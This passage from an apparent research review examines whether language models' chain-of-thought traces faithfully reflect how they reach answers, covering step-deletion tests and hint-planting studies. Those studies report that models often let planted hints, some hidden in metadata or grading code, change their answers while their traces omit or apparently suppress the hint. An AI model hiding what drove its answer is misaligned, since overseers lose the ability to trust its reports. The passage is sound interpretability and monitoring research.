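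Asking the same 16 models for written reasoning raised scores on the reasoning benchmarks for 14 of them and on the knowledge benchmarks for nine. Wang and colleagues found a significant overall improvement only in reasoning. That agrees with the fast and slow comparison but seems to conflict with *Thinking to Recall*. The form of the questions may explain the difference. Many knowledge benchmarks list the right answer among the options, which already helps the model recall it, while SimpleQA requires the model to recall the answer unaided.

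Models seem to rely on those answer options. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right choice, accuracy on SciQ fell sharply for every model tested. A model that had recalled the fact independently should have noticed that it was missing, so a good score on a knowledge benchmark may partly measure recognition rather than recall.

### One answer, several labels

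Suppose a model names the tenth king of Nepal correctly, but only after listing the other nine. The methods disagree about which ability it has used:

| Method | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Amount of transformation | Mostly knowledge, with some counting |
| Fast and slow answers | Reasoning, because only the slow answer is right |
| Asking for the fact directly | Missing knowledge, if the model has to reply at once |
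| KI | Knowledge, because each step is true |
| InfoGain | Reasoning, if the list makes the right name more likely |

These labels are all defensible, but they can't all describe the same pair of underlying abilities. A fall in InfoGain is a different finding from a fall in the gain from slow thinking, even if two papers call both "worse reasoning".

The distinction between knowledge and reasoning is still useful. By every method, mathematics gains more from reasoning than recall-heavy subjects do, and in both studies that compare model sizes, larger models improve more reliably on knowledge. Supplying facts fixed the Wikipedia questions but not the programs, a difference that would matter to a developer deciding whether to buy a medical database. These results support using "knowledge" and "reasoning" to describe what a task requires or what would fix an error. They are weaker evidence that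 the two are separate quantities inside a model that training can change independently.

### Whether the trace records the computation

Even if the abilities were fully separate, step scores would reveal them only if the trace reflected how the model reached its answer. A trace that does this is called faithful. Faithfulness is different from validity, since a faithful trace may record bad reasoning, and a model may compose a valid argument after it has settled on an answer.

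There is a theoretical reason to expect some faithfulness on hard problems. A language model does a limited number of operations in sequence for each token. Nwadike and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that a model therefore cannot do some computations whose length grows with the problem unless it can write down intermediate results and read them back. To multiply two very long numbers, for instance, a model would probably have to write down partial products. It would then be using at least part of the trace to compute its answer.

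The argument leaves open how hard a problem has to be and which of the written steps matter. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Changing and removing steps

The simplest test of faithfulness is to edit the trace. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. In the bladder cancer question, a researcher could replace "cisplatin cross-links DNA" with a claim that cisplatin kills cancer cells mainly through free radicals, and let the model finish. If it now picks C, it was using the step. If it still picks D, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or noticed the error and corrected it without saying so.

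Deleting a step from a model's reasoning often doesn't change the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed single steps from the traces of four models on MATH-500 and had a judge model produce an answer from what was left. At every level of difficulty, the judge's answer stayed the same for more than 90% of the steps removed. The steps that did change it weren't concentrated in the hardest problems.

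The models may have used some of the 90% of steps that appeared unnecessary. If a trace mentions cisplatin three times, deleting any one mention changes nothing, but deleting all three might. When *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted or rewrote one step at a time, the model could recover the answer from the other steps even when the altered one was important. For its main experiments, the paper instead kept only a chosen set of steps and checked whether those were enough. In the MATH-500 test, the judge can also fill gaps with its own knowledge, so the test measures what a reader needs more than what the model that wrote the trace needed.

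*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each reasoning step causally affects the model's own answer. In Kimi-K2.6, a large model, about 35% of the steps had almost no effect. The paper calls these steps "decorative", and smaller models generally had more of them. Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work. A step can therefore be both true and valid and still have almost no effect on the answer.

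The experiments in *Thinking to Recall* give mixed evidence. Meaningless filler helped the model, but its own recalled facts helped more, so the content of those steps did affect what it went on to say.

### Planting a hint

A second kind of test adds information to the question that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the model reports using it. For example, a researcher might add that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches from D to C and its trace discusses only free radicals, the trace omits a cause of the answer.

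Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints suggested what the user believed, while others hid the answer in the question's metadata or in what looked like grading code. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these, the hint influenced the answer. Faithfulness here means the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint:

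$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{influenced answers that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted it better than size did. Young builds on an earlier study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

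These percentages depend heavily on the method used to identify acknowledgments. In separate work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, which is close to chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the large ones may well be real.

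The result also depends on which text one scores. By a keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the thinking contained. Either way, anyone who scores only the final explanation, as Hwang and colleagues did for the R1 models, is scoring the less complete text.

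Neither the KI nor InfoGain can detect whether a hint influenced the model's answer. If the professor suggests D, the right answer, the model may accept it and then write the sound trace about cisplatin. Both scores would be high because the facts are true and the steps make D more likely, even though the model might have chosen C without the suggestion. A detail such as the patient's income could influence the answer in the same way, even if nobody included it as a hint.

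But a model that fails to mention a hint may still have reasoned the way the rest of its trace describes. Nwadike and colleagues cite the objection that these tests don't separate whether the written steps helped cause the answer from whether they mention everything that did. A hint may lead the model to an argument that it then uses to reach its answer. Similarly, a doctor who reads a colleague's opinion before looking at a scan may still reason from the scan and not mention the colleague in the notes.

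### Judging the text as an explanation

The best defense of step scores is that they can catch errors that would mislead readers, even if the scores don't describe the model's inner workings. People read these traces and act on them, so the false claim about carboplatin can mislead a doctor whether or not it influenced the model's answer. The KI would catch that error. Likewise, an error in a worked solution can mislead a student who learns a method from it.

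Similarly, Nwadike and colleagues don't think imperfect faithfulness disqualifies traces as evidence, and they want researchers to measure and improve faithfulness. They also ask anyone who uses traces as evidence of reasoning to report whether the traces reflect the model's decisions, but Wu and colleagues report no test of this.

The reply is enough for checking an explanation before a doctor reads it, and for the finding that SFT made the traces of Qwen2.5-7B more consistent with textbooks, because that finding is about text. It isn't enough for the claim that SFT made the model reason worse. Supporting that claim would require changing steps in the traces of the SFT and RL models and seeing how often the answers change to match. If the SFT model kept its answers after its steps changed, a low InfoGain would be weak evidence of how it had reached them.
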